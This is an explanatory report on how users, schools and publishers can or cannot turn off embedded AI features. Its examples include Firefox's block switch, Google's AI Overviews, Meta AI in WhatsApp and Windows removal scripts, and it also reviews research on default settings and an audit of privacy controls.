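The arrangement works less well for the other participants, who depend on the organiser to switch the AI off. Someone who doesn't want AI to summarise their remarks can ask the organiser, say less, or leave, none of which is easy for a job applicant or a junior employee. Only organisers with the right licence can use the control, and it covers only Microsoft's functions, so a participant can still run another company's note-taking software on their own computer.

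### Firefox's master switch

On 2 February 2026, Mozilla announced in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that a new page in the browser's settings would bring together the controls for generative AI features, with one switch to block all of them. The page arrived with version 148, and all users were due to have it by the end of the month, according to Make Tech Easier's *Firefox's New AI Controls Let You Remove All AI Features*.

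The switch has the label "Block AI enhancements", so the user turns it on to turn the AI off. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* lists five features that it covers:

- translation of web pages
- suggested descriptions for images that the user adds to a PDF
- suggested names and contents for groups of tabs
- key points from a page, which the user can read before opening the link
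- a sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot

When a user blocks these features, Firefox disables them, removes their buttons, deletes any models it had downloaded to run them on the computer, and stops showing pop-ups that promote them.

The switch also blocks any generative features that Mozilla later adds to Firefox. Someone who had instead blocked the five existing features one at a time would presumably still get new ones. Mozilla promises that the user's choices "stay in place across updates", which addresses the kind of setting resets that iPhone and Windows users have complained about.

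Firefox's master switch for AI features allows exceptions. Each feature has its own menu with three options. "Blocked" turns it off, "Available" means the user can see and use it, and "Enabled" means the user has opted in. A person can block everything, set translation back to "Available", and still have Firefox block AI features added later.

Users who block AI features for privacy may want to keep translation on, because Firefox translates pages on their own computer. Someone who blocks it and then pastes a foreign-language letter into a translation website sends the letter to another company. Users may also want to keep the suggested image descriptions, which mainly help other people. Blind readers rely on descriptions to know what a picture in a PDF shows, and someone who no longer sees the suggestions may not think to write any.

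Firefox's off switch leaves plenty of AI running. It doesn't cover what Mozilla calls traditional machine learning, which Firefox has used for years to classify, rank or personalise things. It doesn't affect websites or search engines either, so AI answers will still appear at the top of search results. It does affect browser extensions that use Firefox's own AI, but not those that send text to an outside AI service. The controls are only in the desktop version.

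Most of these limits are sensible, since a browser that removed AI from every website would be a very different product, and few people who object to chatbots also object to autocomplete. But Mozilla decides which features count as generative AI, and anyone who doesn't want any software analysing their browsing would have to look for other settings too.

Firefox shows that a company can build a master switch that covers AI features it hasn't yet released. A Windows switch would be harder to build because Microsoft has AI in the operating system, in separate apps and in online services, some of which businesses pay for, while Mozilla had five features in one program. That difference would justify some gaps in a Windows switch, but it doesn't explain why Windows has no master switch.

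### Two choices that owners didn't have

Firefox users gained a control in early 2026. A year earlier, some owners of Amazon's Echo speakers had lost one.

An Echo listens for a wake word, usually "Alexa", and then sends a recording of the request to Amazon's servers. Some owners could stop this with a setting named "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the Echo turn the speech into text itself and send Amazon only the text. The setting worked only on three models, in the United States, with the device set to English.

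In March 2025 Amazon told users of the setting that it would end on March 28. The company said that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that relied on the processing power of its cloud, and that few customers had used the setting.

Amazon moved these owners to another setting, "Don't save recordings". Their speech now goes to Amazon, which says it deletes the recording after dealing with the request. Owners have to trust it to do so, whereas before the change Amazon couldn't keep or misuse their recordings because it never received them. They also lose Voice ID, which recognises who in the household is speaking.

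Amazon's first reason is only partly convincing. A speaker can't run a large language model, so the model does have to run in the cloud. But the old setting already sent the text of each request to the cloud, and a language model can work from text. Amazon's servers probably recognise speech more accurately than a chip in a cheap speaker, and maintaining two systems costs money. Those are fair reasons to drop the setting, but they don't show that the new features made keeping it impossible.

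The second reason, low use, is less convincing because Amazon offered the setting on only three Echo models, so many of the people who never used it couldn't have. An owner who now wants to stop recordings from going to Amazon has to press the button that turns off the microphone, which also stops the speaker from hearing commands. Anyone who bought one of the three models because of the setting no longer has the privacy it provided.

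LG television owners had the opposite experience. They couldn't delete the Copilot tile, but it took nothing away from them and did very little unless someone opened it. Until LG relented, an owner's only sure way to avoid unwanted additions was to keep the television off the internet, which would also have cut off its streaming apps.

LG agreed to make the tile removable soon after the complaints spread. Amazon didn't bring back the Echo setting, although Echo owners had a much stronger case on privacy. The difference probably has more to do with what each change required of the company than with how serious the complaints were. LG only had to let people delete a link to a website, which it didn't depend on. Amazon would have had to keep a separate way of recognising speech for a small group of customers while it was rebuilding Alexa around the cloud.

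### Unofficial removal tools

Some Windows users who want to remove more AI features than Microsoft allows use software by independent developers, such as RemoveWindowsAI, a free script by a developer who uses the name zoicware. Posch (2025), in *Automatically Remove AI Features From Windows 11*, recommended it as "a good start" but noted that frequent changes to Windows make such a script hard to keep up to date.

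zoicware's *Remove Windows Ai* is a script meant to remove all AI features from Windows 11. It first changes registry entries to disable Copilot, Recall, Click to Do and the AI in Paint, Edge, Office and Photos. Some of these entries are the administrator policies described above. As the developer explains in *Remove Windows AI Documentation*, this means that Windows may grey out some settings on a personal PC and show a message that the owner's organisation manages them.

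The script then deletes the AI software, including packages that Microsoft has marked as non-removable. To do this, it bypasses protections that normally stop even the PC's owner from deleting parts of Windows. It also edits a file of rules that Windows uses to turn features on or off by region, mainly for the European Economic Area. The script can't switch off some features, so zoicware lists them for people to switch off by hand. The developer can't guarantee complete removal on Home editions.

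The script's biggest difficulty is that Microsoft keeps updating the components the script deletes. Notebookcheck counted 62 entries in Microsoft's update list for Phi Silica, the language model on Copilot+ PCs, and any such update might restore a deleted component. Microsoft doesn't say whether updates can restore components that owners removed by the official route. But ChannelNews' *Microsoft Gives Windows 11 Users A Cleaner Way To Remove Copilot* reports that before the April 2026 policy, some people who had uninstalled the Copilot app in the normal way said it came back after major updates.

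To guard against this, RemoveWindowsAI installs a dummy package that Windows treats as a newer version of the AI software, so Windows doesn't install the real one. It can also set up a task that checks whether Windows has updated and, if so, deletes any AI features the update added.

The second defence caused trouble in October 2026 for people whose PCs had an old copy of the clean-up task, with out-of-date rules about what to delete. When Windows updated, the task ran and File Explorer went back to its Windows 10 look. *便利ツールの落とし穴*, a post on the Japanese software blog ソフトアンテナ, describes one user's repair, which involved disabling the task, changing a registry entry, restarting and installing a further update. The blog advises against using the tool on any PC that has to be reliable.

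The script can also disable features people want to keep, such as Voice Access, which lets users control a PC by speaking. Some disabled people depend on it. Users can choose which groups of changes to make, but they can fully reverse them only if they turned on the script's backup mode beforehand.

Using the script requires trust, because a person has to download it from the internet and give it administrator rights. Some antivirus programs identify it as malicious. The developer, zoicware, says this is a false alarm and advises turning the antivirus off temporarily or telling it to ignore the script. People who are unsure can try it first in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can't harm the real one. Windows Central similarly warned about tools that bypass security measures when it covered Winslop, another program for removing AI from Windows.

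None of this suggests that RemoveWindowsAI is malicious. Its code is public, so anyone who can read code can check what it does. But most people can't, and running a stranger's script with the antivirus off is a much bigger security risk than leaving a writing tool in Notepad. For someone mainly worried about security, uninstalling the Copilot app and removing Recall through the normal settings gives much of the benefit without that risk. The script makes more sense for people who object to having the software on their PC at all and who know how to repair Windows when an update goes wrong.

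## AI in search and messaging apps, and what users cannot turn off

A determined Windows owner can delete most of the AI software on a PC, at some risk to the PC. Deleting software doesn't remove the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, because Google generates them on its own servers and sends them as part of the page. It also doesn't work for the Meta AI button in WhatsApp, which is part of the app and opens a chatbot that runs on Meta's servers.

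### How Google produces a summary

More than a billion people were using Google's search summaries, called AI Overviews, by March 2025, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Google's systems decide whether a search gets a summary. Google says it shows one when it expects the summary to add something to the ordinary results and has high confidence in its quality. It tries to avoid summaries on explicit, dangerous or highly sensitive topics, and may leave them out for breaking news.

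When Google generates a search summary, its ranking systems fetch relevant pages from its web index, and a customised version of its Gemini model uses them to write an answer. This is called grounding. PPC Land's *AI Mode* explains that the model draws on the retrieved pages as well as what it learned in training. Google then adds links to pages that support the answer, and sends the answer and links to the user's browser.

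Google's AI Mode is a more conversational version of the same feature. It uses a technique called query fan-out, which turns one question into many related searches and combines the results. In Google's example, a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds becomes separate searches on herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and prevention. A Google executive has said one question can produce hundreds or even thousands of searches.

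An AI search summary reaches the browser as text on a web page, so the user has no model file to delete. A browser extension can hide the summary, but Google has already received the query and presumably generated the answer.

### Settings that leave the summaries in place

Google doesn't offer a setting that turns off AI Overviews. Its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a "core" feature of Search, like knowledge panels (boxes of facts about a person or place), and states that such features "cannot be turned off". AI Mode doesn't seem to have an off switch either, though people usually have to open it themselves. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, reached the same conclusion about both features. Its *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* warned in August 2026 that no parent,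 administrator or student could turn off the AI in Google Search.

The comparison with knowledge panels accurately describes how Google builds the page, but users have good reason to want a switch for AI Overviews alone. A knowledge panel mostly repeats facts from elsewhere, while an AI Overview is newly written text, and Google warns on the same help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

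Several of Google's settings sound as if they might turn off AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results. One is "AI in Search" in Labs, where people sign up to try experimental features. Turning it off ends the experiments but not the summaries. Google used to test AI Overviews in Labs, which may be why people still look for the switch there. Engadget's *How to turn off Google's AI Overviews in web searches* found that the top result for a search on how to turn them off was a Google page about the Labs setting. A note further down that page explained that the setting doesn't disable all AI Overviews.

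Turning off search history doesn't remove the AI. Google says that people without it can still use AI Mode but can't pick up where they left off. On 30 November 2026, Google announced another control, which lets people keep their Search, Maps and Shopping history while opting out of AI training (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026). This control doesn't remove the AI summaries.

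Google Workspace administrators can turn off the "Search and Assistant" service for their organisation's users. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, those users can still use AI Overviews, much as if they had signed out of their accounts. Turning off the service separates Search from the account, so Google doesn't use the account's information or save anything to it.

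### Ways around the summaries

Google's official alternative is the Web filter, which users can select after a search to see only text links, with no AI Overviews. They have to select it again for each new search, and it also leaves out other features they may want, presumably including knowledge panels.

A browser can apply Google's Web filter automatically. Adding the code "udm=14" to the address of a Google results page opens the filter, and many browsers let users create a custom search engine that adds the code to every search. This takes a few minutes to set up on a computer and has to be repeated in each browser. Users can return to Google's usual results page by selecting the "All" tab.

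People also used to add "-ai" to a search, or swear at Google, to avoid AI summaries. In May 2026, Search Engine World's *Turn off Google AI Mode Off?* reported that swearing no longer worked and that "-ai" was unreliable, while udm=14 still seemed to work. Google could change that too, but the Web filter behind it is an official feature, so it is probably more reliable than the unofficial tricks.

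The remaining option is to switch to another search engine. DuckDuckGo, for example, also shows AI answers but lets users turn them off in its settings. Switching is the only one of these options that doesn't send the query to Google. However, the ordinary results may be worse, particularly for local or obscure searches, and people who wanted Google's results without the summary still don't get them.

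### Schools that asked for search without AI

A dispute between Google and American schools in late 2026 tested whether the company would offer a large customer Search without AI. Schools had some leverage because they buy and manage laptops for millions of children, and many already used Google's Chromebooks and classroom software.

In August, Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many students who used Google Classroom. The following month, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York and Los Angeles, announced one-year bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers all grades on school devices. Such bans are hard to enforce if any Google search can produce an AI answer. Common Sense Media had tested Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode on 180 homework assignments, and the features completed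 all of them.

Google changed its policy on 3 November, saying that Gemini and Search would be "entirely off" for school students until administrators turned them on, according to *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). Administrators would be choosing between Search with AI and no Search, although the policy resembles the opt-in that critics of embedded AI features usually ask for. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, told The New York Times that students at schools that banned AI "will not have access to search".

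Google described the change as "more choice, not less". Tangermann (2026) disagreed in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, arguing that an AI-free version would be "trivially easy" for Google to build and that ordinary users, too, had been asking for one. Senator Bernie Sanders accused the company of "extortion".

Google's technical argument is that Search and AI are "deeply integrated". That is true in one sense, since Google has long used AI models to understand queries and rank pages, and it might not be able to remove them all. But the schools mainly complained about generated answers, and Google's Web filter already shows results without AI Overviews. Google could almost certainly offer schools a version of that page that students can't switch away from, though it may have commercial or educational reasons not to.

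The Los Angeles school district removed AI Overviews from its devices without waiting for Google to act, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Parents raised the issue with a school board committee on Friday 13 November, and the feature was gone by Monday. The district, which has half a million students, called the step temporary and didn't explain how it had done it. According to the report, it probably used another company's software. Fairfax County in Virginia has developed a browser plug-in for the same purpose.

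These tools work only if Google keeps letting the districts use Search and the summaries stay in a form the tools can detect. The school must also control the device, so the tools may not work on a student's personal phone.

Google has offered a compromise on homework. When Search recognises a school problem, it will guide students through the steps instead of going straight to the answer. Google planned to start testing this in selected schools in November. It could help teachers who worry about copying, but not those who want students to read the sources themselves. Merod (2026) reported in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* that more school leaders and policymakers were objecting by 1 December.

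### What publishers can refuse

Website owners now have more control over AI Overviews than search users do. A publisher can keep its pages out of the summaries, but the summaries still appear in search results.

Until 2026, a publisher could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by using the "nosnippet" instruction, which also removed the short extracts under its links in ordinary results. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* describes nosnippet as "all-or-nothing". Another control, Google-Extended, covered training and Google's separate Gemini products but had no effect on AI Overviews.

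In June 2026 Google began testing a control that lets website owners exclude their sites from only the AI features in Search. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reported that a small group of British owners would get it first, followed by the rest of the world. Sites are included by default. If an owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to it in the AI features and stops using its pages to write the answers, usually within a few days. Google promises this won't affect the site's ranking in ordinary results.

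A publisher that opts out also loses any visitors who would have come through the summaries. Google warns in *Search generative AI control* that content from other sites will still appear and "may appear similar to yours". Opting out is therefore unattractive for a news site whose stories also appear on many other sites. If it is the only one to opt out, readers will probably still see a summary of the same news, with links to its competitors. A site with information that nobody else has is in a much stronger position.

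On 3 June Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), made this kind of choice a legal requirement for Google. The CMA had designated Google in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to set rules for the company without first showing that Google has broken the law. Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) goes further than Google's new control. It says publishers must be able to withhold their content from both training and grounding, in Search and in Google's other AI services. Google's documentation says the new control "doesn't affect AI training", so publishers would also need Google-Extended or something like it. Publishers must be able to withhold a single page or a whole section of a site, and Google may not punish them for doing so in the ordinary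 results.

Publishers persuaded the CMA to include fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. They argued that Google might otherwise fine-tune its models on articles they had withheld from grounding. Some also wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because a publisher might feel it had to appear in AI Overviews but not in AI Mode. The CMA did not see a convincing case for more detailed controls.

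The decision also helps users, because Google must take reasonable steps to identify its sources accurately and give readers a clear way to reach them, which should make summaries easier to check. But the CMA based its requirement on publishers' lack of choice, and it did not require Google to offer an off switch to people who search.

The European Commission has moved more slowly. Publishers and advertisers complained about AI Overviews in both the UK and the EU in July 2025, according to Decision Marketing's *CMA forces Google to give publishers greater control*. In December 2025 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for its AI features without paying them properly or giving them a realistic way to refuse. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final decision on whether Google broke the law.

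### The Meta AI button in WhatsApp

Meta brought its AI assistant to WhatsApp users in much of Europe in spring 2025, after launching it elsewhere. The assistant appears as a coloured ring on the chat list. Tapping the ring opens a conversation with Meta AI, which can answer questions and make images. Users can also bring the assistant into a chat with friends by typing "@Meta AI".

WhatsApp gave users no setting to remove the ring-shaped Meta AI button, which stayed even if they deleted their conversation with the assistant. WhatsApp told the BBC in April 2025 that the feature was "entirely optional" and compared it with two other permanent parts of the app, Channels and Status. Competition authorities have since opened cases over Meta AI in WhatsApp.

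"Optional" is accurate when it refers to using the assistant. The button's presence alone doesn't give the assistant access to anyone's messages. Meta says the assistant can read only what people share with it, such as a question typed to it or a group message that mentions it. Meta can read those messages and may use them to improve its AI. Other messages remain encrypted.

The button has nonetheless led people to believe that Meta AI reads all their chats. In summer 2025, social media posts warned that the assistant would have access to them unless users turned on a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy. WhatsApp denied this, and the setting, which does exist, has a different purpose.

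WhatsApp introduced Advanced Chat Privacy in April 2025. The setting is off by default, and users must turn it on separately for each chat, where it applies to everyone. It stops members from exporting the conversation, prevents photos and videos from downloading automatically to their phones, and blocks WhatsApp's AI features in that chat, including Meta AI. It doesn't remove the Meta AI ring from the main screen or stop someone from taking a screenshot or copying a message into another chatbot.

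WhatsApp users who don't want to see the Meta AI button cannot hide it in the app. Users who worry that a friend will share their messages with the assistant have a partial remedy, which is unusual in protecting them from other people's choices as well as their own.

### Encryption and separate consent

WhatsApp messages have end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's device scrambles each message and only the recipient's device has the key to unscramble it. WhatsApp passes the message along but can't read it.

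An AI assistant can weaken the privacy of encrypted messages without breaking the encryption. The recipient's phone has to decrypt a message before the recipient can read it. If an assistant then sends the readable text to a company's server for a summary, the company may learn what the encryption had kept from it.

*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) sets out when the two are compatible. It defines confidentiality to mean that nobody except the sender and the intended recipients may learn anything about a message, including whether it contains a particular word or what letter it begins with. By this definition, a company would breach confidentiality even if it saw only a summary of the message or a label such as "medical".

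"How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI" concludes that companies should not use encrypted messages to train AI models shared among users. For other AI features, it recommends processing messages on the device where possible. If they must be processed elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use them, and the system should use them only to answer that user's request. The paper adds that a company should not advertise its service as end-to-end encrypted without qualification if it sends messages to a third party by default.

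Knodel and colleagues' fourth recommendation, on consent, is that AI assistants in encrypted apps should generally be off until the user opts in, and that agreeing to use the app shouldn't count as agreeing to the assistant. They add that a single yes or no may not be enough. A person might accept summaries of a work chat but not of a family one, or change their mind later, and the other people in the chat may deserve a say.

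Recipients have always been free to share what they receive, but an assistant can process every chat automatically, without the recipient deciding to forward anything. The same distinction applies to Recall.

The paper also argues that journalists and dissidents are safer when everyone's conversations are encrypted, because using an encrypted app then doesn't make them stand out. If most people's chats routinely passed through an AI company, some of that protection could disappear.

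This argument is strongest against assistants that run automatically and send text to a company that can read it. It is much weaker against a model that runs on the recipient's own phone, which is why the authors prefer that design. It is also weaker against Meta AI's basic chatbot in WhatsApp, because someone has to choose to share each message.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta announced its own approach, called Private Processing, in April 2025, a month after the paper's date. The system is meant to run AI features on WhatsApp messages in the cloud without letting Meta or WhatsApp read them.

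The phone first obtains a credential showing that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It then sends the request through a relay run by another company, so that Meta doesn't see the user's internet address. Before sending any text, the phone checks that the server is running software that Meta has publicly logged. It encrypts the messages so that only a protected area of the server can open them. The model generates its answer there, and the system sends it back without keeping the messages.

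WhatsApp's Private Processing resembles Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and its protected area does the same job as the enclave that Recall uses on a PC. The first feature to use it was a summary of unread messages, which WhatsApp launched in the United States in June 2025 and left off by default. Ordinary conversations with Meta AI did not go through Private Processing at that point, so people who trusted the chatbot because they had heard of the system were mistaken.

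If it works as Meta describes, Private Processing meets the paper's main conditions for processing messages outside the phone. But its protection differs from encryption between two phones, where the company never has the key, because the text is briefly readable on a machine in a data centre. Its secrecy then depends on the machine's chips and software having no serious flaws. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the type of protected area such machines use, often with physical access to the machine. Private Processing is still far better than sending messages to an ordinary server, though a person with dangerous secrets might reasonably avoid both.

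Private Processing does less to address consent. A user can opt in to a summary without the agreement of the people who wrote the messages. Meta points to Advanced Chat Privacy as their way to object, but they would have to know about the setting and turn it on in each chat. The paper recommends instead that AI features stay off until people agree.

### Gemini in other apps

Meta controls its own assistant in WhatsApp, but the phone may have another. In June 2025 Google told Android users by email that Gemini would soon be able to help them use Phone, Messages and WhatsApp, "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". The change took effect on 7 July.

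Many people took this to mean that Gemini would start reading their WhatsApp messages even if they had opted out. The email was easy to read that way because it announced new access to private apps and didn't clearly explain how to refuse it.

Google gave a more reassuring explanation, saying the change let people use Gemini to send messages, make calls and set timers while keeping Gemini Apps Activity off. Previously, they had to let Google store their activity to use these functions. Google said that with the setting off, it would not review their conversations with Gemini or use them to improve its models, but would keep them for up to 72 hours. It also said on its help page at the time that Gemini could not itself read or summarise WhatsApp messages.

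This change was an improvement for people who wanted a voice assistant without a permanent record, but it made things worse for those who had turned off Gemini Apps Activity believing this kept Gemini out of their apps. To keep it out, they needed to use the separate page for disconnecting Gemini from other apps.

Administrators face a similar problem in Google's Workspace software, where Gemini is on by default. An organisation can turn it off in Drive and Docs, but turning it off in one app does not stop it from using that app's files elsewhere. Google notes that an employee can still open Gemini in Gmail and ask about a spreadsheet they own.

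### The confusion over Gmail

Gmail's smart features caused similar alarm in November 2025. Articles and social media posts claimed that Google had begun using people's emails to train its AI and that users had to turn off smart features to stop it. Malwarebytes, a security company whose article had helped spread the claim, later corrected it.

Google called the reports misleading. It said that it had not changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for years, and that "we do not use your Gmail content for training our Gemini AI model".

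The misunderstanding was easy to make because someone who turns on smart features agrees to let Google use the content of their email for functions such as sorting messages into categories, suggesting replies and adding flights to a calendar. Google therefore processes the email, and some of these functions now use Gemini, but this processing is separate from training.

Google has more than one setting for its smart features. One covers Gmail, Chat and Meet, and others control whether Google can use the same data across Workspace and in products such as Maps. A person who turns off only the first may still have the others on. The defaults vary by country, and Google leaves smart features off in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan unless people turn them on.

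Google's denial covers only the claim about training. Some people object to Gemini reading their email at all, and plaintiffs in a United States lawsuit accuse the company of giving Gemini that access without permission.

### When other people leave the assistant on

Suppose everyone in a group chat has an assistant that reads the chat automatically. If one member turns theirs off, at least one assistant will still read the chat unless every other member does the same.

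Suppose one member of a group chat of *n* people has turned the assistant off, and each of the others independently leaves it on with probability *p*. The chance that everyone else has also turned it off is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). With five people and *p* = 30%, this is 0.7^4, or about 24%. So even though most people have switched the assistant off, about three times in four at least one other member of the chat still has it on.

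| Chance that each person leaves it on | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 39% |
| 30% | 70% | 24% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

*The chance that a member who has turned the assistant off avoids everyone else's.*

The formula assumes that people choose independently, which they probably don't. Friends recommend settings to each other, and a group of privacy lawyers will differ from a group of teenagers. Suppose that in half of all five-person groups nobody uses the assistant, and in the other half each person has a 60% chance of leaving it on. The average chance of leaving it on is still 30%, but a member who is equally likely to be in either kind of group avoids the assistant about 51% of the time, not 24%.

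The example also assumes that an assistant reads the chat whenever the assistant is on. Meta AI in WhatsApp doesn't, so the table overstates its risk. The calculation fits automatic notification summaries better, though a summary made on a friend's phone is much less intrusive than one made on a server where a company can read the text.

If one person in a WhatsApp chat turns on Advanced Chat Privacy, it blocks WhatsApp's own AI features for everyone in the chat, whatever the others would have chosen. It doesn't control an assistant built into a member's phone or computer, which is why Signal went further and blocked screen capture on Windows.

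Requiring everyone's agreement would also protect a member who objects, but it would make the feature almost useless. If each of five people independently had a 30% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about 0.2% of the time. Giving each member a veto is a reasonable compromise for a family or a group of friends. In a group of two hundred school parents, someone would probably use the veto, and people in a group that large have the best reason to want summaries.

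## Why people who do not want a feature often leave it on

A person who leaves an AI assistant on in a group chat may want it there, or may never have thought about it. Researchers have studied this kind of inaction for decades, mostly with pensions, organ donation and shopping. They have found that a default can decide what a large share of people end up with, but it is much harder to find out how many of those people mind.

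### What experiments on defaults have found

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 participants. Each set compared two groups who faced the same choice, one with an opt-in default and the other with an opt-out default. The size of the default effect is the difference between what the two groups chose.

On average, the opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 sets of results where people made a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. If 40% of people would switch on a feature that is off by default, an effect of that size would mean about 67% have it on when it is on by default.

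This is a large effect for such a small change. The paper compares it with the average effect of 0.23 found in a review of efforts to get people to eat more healthily, such as smaller plates and nutrition labels.

However, the results varied widely around this average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the opt-out default reduced uptake. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the differences between results, so some defaults have much stronger effects than others. The analysis covers studies collected up to May 2017, before generative AI features existed. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) adds that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early experiments.

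Defaults had larger effects when people were choosing products or services, a pattern relevant to software. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may have weaker preferences about products than about other things.

Psychologists usually give three explanations for default effects:

- effort, because keeping the default takes less work than changing it
- implied endorsement, because people read the default as advice from whoever set it
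- the reference point, because people treat what they already have as normal and experience giving it up as a loss

To test these explanations, two trained coders rated how strongly each one would have applied in each experiment, given its design. Defaults had larger effects in experiments where the coders saw more implied endorsement or a stronger reference point. Effort made no detectable difference, though it is probably the explanation most people would think of first.

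The paper warns against reading much into its result for effort, because the experiments rarely varied how hard it was to reject the default. Outside experiments, that effort varies greatly. In Chile, people could once refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but the government later required a notarised statement. Refusing AI can take one switch, as in Firefox, or a separate setting for each Office app on each computer. Effort therefore probably matters more for AI features than it did in these experiments.

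People can take a default as a recommendation. Someone setting up their first PC may well assume that a feature is on because the PC works better that way. This effect could be weaker for some AI features, because in one experiment defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Someone who thinks Microsoft adds Copilot buttons for its own benefit won't take them as advice.

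Pensions show the effect of defaults outside the laboratory. *The Limits of Defaults* reports that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default, and 50% joined when it wasn't. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default, 50% of employees join either way, 14% refuse either way, and the remaining 36% keep whichever default their employer chose.

If more than a third of people follow the default on a decision that affects their income in old age, many will surely do the same with a writing tool in Notepad. But people rarely look at a pension plan, while an AI button is on the screen every day and may eventually annoy someone into looking for the switch. Software users also may not know that they have a choice, as new employees usually do. The first difference makes people less likely to keep the default and the second makes them more likely to, so the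 pension figures can't predict what percentage of people will keep an AI feature they would not have switched on.

### Designs that discourage refusal

Beignon and colleagues collected new AI interface elements in late 2024 and found that companies steer people towards AI in many ways besides the default setting. They gathered examples partly through open calls on Mastodon, and included only elements that the company had labelled or presented as AI.

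They then grouped the examples with tags such as "takes up space" and "unremovable", and compared the groups with an existing catalogue of deceptive design patterns. They identified two broad strategies. Companies favored AI features over older ones, and they described AI in ways that made it seem desirable and hid its weaknesses.

Some designs made AI harder to avoid. In Notion, an app for notes and documents, pressing the space bar, a key people use constantly, could open the AI assistant. Other commands needed a slash, which people rarely type by accident. The French search engine Qwant put a large AI answer above its ordinary results, so people had to scroll further to reach them.

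Other products had no complete off switch at the time. Strava, an app for recording runs and bike rides, added AI comments on people's activities without letting them turn the comments off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically. Viewers could turn this off for one video at a time, but the researchers found no setting that turned it off permanently.

Beignon and colleagues also found that many apps offered "maybe later" or "ignore for the moment" instead of a "no" button, as Google Play did for one of its AI features. A person then has to refuse every time the app asks, but only has to accept once. If someone has a 5% chance of accepting each prompt, perhaps by mistake or because they are tired of being asked, the chance that they accept at least once in 20 prompts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

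Some designs probably keep people from switching AI off by making it look like the normal or recommended choice. Snapchat showed its assistant in the list of conversations, as if it were a friend. A friend who stops writing gradually drops down the list, but the assistant stayed at the top and people couldn't remove it. In Notion, AI features took up nearly a third of the toolbar. Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in two toolbars, in the menu bar, in pop-up hints and whenever someone selected text.

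The second strategy was to describe AI attractively, as magical and helpful. Many companies marked AI features with a sparkle icon and purple shading, while their other icons were plain black and white. They also gave assistants names such as Copilot and Companion. Qwant called its AI answer a "flash" response, although it appeared long after the ordinary search results.

Calling all of this deception would be unfair. Beignon and colleagues don't accuse designers of intending harm, and they themselves write that the patterns are "not deceptive per se", because people know they are using AI and nobody tricks them into buying something. A company has to tell people about a new feature somehow, and a colourful button is a fairly ordinary way to do so.

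The complaint is much stronger when people can't permanently refuse a feature. A company can promote a feature heavily and still let people refuse it. Snapchat, for example, could have introduced its assistant at the top of the chat list and then let people delete it.

The researchers, who object to AI's environmental impact, didn't test whether any of these designs changed people's behavior, so their collection can't show how many people gave in to them.

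### Which controls companies offer

A more recent audit, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), does count how often products have particular controls. It examined 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026. The researchers started with the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies, and two others with popular chatbots, then dropped four that had no suitable product. The products include chatbots such as ChatGPT and embedded features such as Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI and Copilot in Windows.

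The researchers used an AI model to collect the companies' privacy policies, help pages and technical documentation. A second AI agent rechecked each page, and the researchers then reviewed them all by hand. They listed every setting or action that lets someone stop or limit what the AI does or how the company uses data. They found 788 and sorted them into 32 types, eight of which are shown in the table.

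| What a person can do | Products that offer it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turn an AI feature on or off | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| Require approval before an AI agent acts | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| Turn off or limit the AI's memory | 18 of 28 | 64% |
| Refuse the use of their data for training | 18 of 29 | 62% |
| Stop the product listening for a wake word | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| Stop unrequested suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 | 33% |
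| Limit the capture of their screen and activity | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| Refuse to let the company's staff or contractors read their data | 6 of 30 | 20% |

*The totals differ because some controls make no sense for some products. A standalone chatbot, for example, doesn't need a switch that turns off the AI.*

Most products have an off switch of some kind, but Kochar and colleagues found 67 such settings in the 18 products, an average of nearly four per product. Someone who wants all the AI off may therefore have to find several switches in each one.

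Far fewer products, only a third, let people stop the AI's unrequested suggestions and background activity. In the others, a person who likes asking the assistant an occasional question may have to turn it off to stop it from interrupting. Many will presumably put up with the interruptions instead, and the company will then count them as having the feature on.

It can also be hard to find out whether a feature needs switching off. The companies' documentation gives the default for only 40% of the settings and actions, and for only 19% of those that require people to write to the company to opt out.

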